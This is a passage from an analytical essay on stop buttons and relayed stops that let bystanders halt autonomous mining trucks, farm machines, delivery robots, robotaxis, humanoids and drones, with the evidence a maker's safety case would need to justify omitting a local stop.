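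A collision at an Australian mine shows the limits of both approaches. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control room operator told a driverless truck to turn at a junction that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The truck collided with a water cart coming the other way, whose driver didn't know the truck's path. A radio call to the control room would have been too slow, and a stop button in the cart's cab would have helped only if the driver had recognised the turn early enough.

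WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes the other incident, in which two haul trucks halted when a communications trailer failed. People on site believed the trucks could not start driving themselves again, but both drove forward as two operators were about to board them. ISO 17757 requires an operator to intervene before a machine restarts after an all-stop or a remote stop, but apparently no intervention was required here after a halt caused by a lost link. Anyone who has to approach a stationary truck needs a stop that stays on until a person cancels it.

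### Farms

Farm machines look like mining machines, but the public can get much closer to them. KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025), a position paper from Germany's commission on occupational safety and standards, notes that the danger zones are generally accessible to the public. KAN wants these machines to detect everyone reliably, including children and people with disabilities. It considers current assistance systems inadequate for this and wants tests with adult and child dummies standing, kneeling and lying down.

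ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the first part of ISO 18497, sets general design principles that committees can use to develop standards for particular machines. It has headings for obstacle protection, operating zones, monitoring and alarms, but none for an emergency stop. Its final draft, ISO (2024), classes people as obstacles and defines obstacle protection as a system that uses information from sensors or bumpers to avoid harmful contact. The standard therefore treats a person walking in the field mainly as someone the machine should detect. It also excludes operations on public roads.

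Codes of practice for farmers concentrate on staff. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021) advises farms to control access to the operating zone, instruct staff before they enter it, and hold regular drills that include the safety stop. A walker who climbs over a gate will not have had this instruction. Grain Producers Australia also warns that safe access and communication can be difficult in an emergency, which is a particular problem when a stop has to be relayed.

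Suppose a driverless tractor pulls a 12-metre-wide cultivator at 10 kilometres an hour. It travels about 167 metres in the 60 seconds that a relayed stop takes. A walker who sees it from 20 metres away has seven seconds and should use them to get out of its way, but a child asleep in the crop can't react, so only detection can protect them.

A local stop button becomes useful once somebody is caught in the machinery. Both the tractor and the equipment behind it should have one within reach of a person standing on the ground. If the only button were in the empty cab, rescuers would have to climb up to it, and according to KAN, climbing on and off causes at least half of all accidents with manually operated farm machinery. A sign at each gate should give the field's name and a staffed telephone number. Farms on busy footpaths could also put a stop button at the gate, as the mines do.

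### Streets, homes and the air

The case for a local stop is strongest for pavement robots. They are slow enough for people to reach and light enough to brake within about a metre, and a false stop usually delays them by only a few minutes. None of the standards for trucks, mines or farms was written for them. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, is closer, but Salvini and colleagues identified gaps in how its 2014 edition covers bystanders. Japan's mandatory button therefore gives strangers more than the international standards do. The robots still need a line to their controller to deal with blocked ramps.

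The right approach for a robotaxi depends on its speed. When it is parked, somebody beside it can press a button, and a false stop mostly delays a passenger. At 40 kilometres an hour nobody can reach the button, and if a hacker or a faulty circuit triggered it, the car behind might not stop in time. It therefore makes sense to have an outside button for low speeds and to make the car's software and remote staff responsible for stopping it at higher speeds.

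In a home, the person in danger may be a child or a guest who has never seen the robot, and the owner may be out. A call centre is slow, and many families would not want its staff watching their living room through the robot's cameras. A robot vacuum cleaner or a wheeled helper should therefore have a large button on its body that cuts the power to the motors.

A humanoid can stay upright only while its motors have power. Ding and colleagues note that no dedicated safety standard yet governs how an industrial humanoid responds to a stop command. Their test relied on safety equipment outside the robot. A living room doesn't have that equipment, so a home humanoid would have to carry its own.

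Ding and colleagues also cite work on a software monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes before it loses that ability. The monitor would help even though it gives a probability rather than a guarantee. False stops do less harm when a robot always keeps itself able to stop within one step, and reducing that harm is the change that matters most in the net-effect test. Until someone has shown that such robots stay upright after nearly every stop, it would be wiser to keep tall, heavy ones away from small children.

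For drones, the choice depends on height. Someone caught in a rotor needs the power cut at once, but making a drone fall from 30 metres could do as much harm as whatever the person below fears. If the two harms are equal, the person would have to be more than 50 per cent sure of the danger for an immediate stop to do more good than harm, and a stranger on the ground can seldom be that sure. A stop relayed through the controller takes a minute, plus about 15 seconds for the descent, which gives the person time to move out from under the drone.

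### Designs that combine the two

The most useful combination is a button that halts the machine and calls the controller at the same time. With the times assumed above, the robot pinning the wheelchair stops after 4 seconds. The button places the call and identifies the robot, so nobody has to find a number or read out an identifier. About 44 seconds after the passer-by first noticed the danger, the controller could have connected, listened, decided and sent a command to reverse. Releasing the latched button would add a few seconds. The halt must not depend on the call, or a dead radio link would disable both.

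Some machines are better held or slowed than stopped. A bystander could press a *hold* control that keeps a parked robotaxi where it is, makes a drone hover or slows a tractor to a crawl while a human decides what to do. A hold does less damage than a full stop when somebody uses it by mistake, so designers can offer it on machines where an ordinary stop button would fail the net-effect test.

A control that calls a responsible controller should not be red and mushroom-shaped, because somebody might mistake it for an emergency stop and reach under a machine that still has power. The machine also needs a fallback for when no controller answers.

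A third design, Weinstein's, is a button that works only at low speed. With the same delay and braking as before, a car stops in about 2 metres from 10 kilometres an hour and nearly 16 metres from 40. A false stop at 10 kilometres an hour would jolt the passengers but would be unlikely to injure them, and it would give a driver behind much more time to react.

However, any condition on a stop can go wrong. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, describes an aircraft whose software blocked the thrust reversers, which help it brake, even though it was on the ground. The aircraft ran off the runway and people died. Similarly, a faulty speed sensor could disable a robotaxi's stop button while the car rolled slowly over somebody's leg. The button should work whenever the car can't measure its speed.

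### When a maker can call a local stop impractical

The two-part requirement lets a maker replace the local stop with a route to a human where the stop is impractical. "Impractical" should mean that no local control, including a hold or a low-speed button, would reduce the total harm. Expense should count only when it is grossly out of proportion to the injuries the control would prevent. If makers could choose their own definition, they might rule out stops for being expensive, ugly or likely to be misused.

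The maker could use a safety case to defend the claim that the machine is sufficiently safe without a local stop. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) describe a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument would start with the maker's broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them.

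| Claim the maker has to support | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| A local stop would not help, or would do more harm than good | Stop trials during every normal manoeuvre, and records from a trial fleet with buttons |
| No combined design would do better | The same trials with a hold control and a low-speed button |
| The relayed stop is fast enough | Times from first notice to standstill, measured with strangers, including the slowest |
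| The relayed stop works when many people call at once | A drill with a surge of calls and a partial network failure |
| People can reasonably do what the design asks of them | Trials with children, disabled people and people who can't read the local language |
| The machine stays safe outside its intended conditions | Tests in bad weather, without a signal and beyond its usual area |

The last row follows Hawkins and colleagues, who want separate arguments for operation inside and outside the conditions the designers planned for. They also want evidence that the list of hazards is good enough. Otherwise, a maker that never considered a person underneath its car could produce a tidy argument that left out the worst accident. They assume that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. A regulator should set that definition, because a maker has an interest in choosing a lenient one.

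The row about reasonable demands draws on one of the Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives. A maker should demand less of the general public than of selected and trained staff, and a child may need a different interface from an adult. A relayed stop that requires a trapped person to download an app does not meet this objective, even if the control room responds quickly. The club also suggests asking a group of inventive people to think of ways to misuse a system. They could try to halt the machine for fun with each proposed control, which would give the maker a less speculative estimate of pranks.

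Collecting the evidence takes more work than giving a demonstration. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one stop in 100 makes a robot fall over, a maker needs about 300 stops in a row without a fall. At the prank rate assumed above, a trial fleet of 100 robots with buttons would produce roughly 90 false stops in six months, which is enough to estimate the usual delay. But if one false stop in 200 injures somebody, there is a 64 per cent chance that nobody would be injured during the trial, so the maker would need a larger fleet or tests with dummies.

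Someone independent of the maker should review the safety case, and the maker should publish the response times and the number of unanswered calls. Until that evidence exists, makers should fit the stop by default. Permission to omit it should expire when the machine gets heavier or faster, when it moves to a new kind of place, or when there are fewer controllers per machine than was assumed in the safety case.

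On these criteria, a drone maker could probably justify giving strangers no way to bring down a drone overhead, but not omitting a stop button for someone whose hair is caught in one. A robotaxi company could justify disabling an outside stop button while the car is moving fast, but would struggle to defend having no button that works when the car is parked. A company whose delivery robots travel at walking pace on level pavements has almost no case for omitting a stop button.
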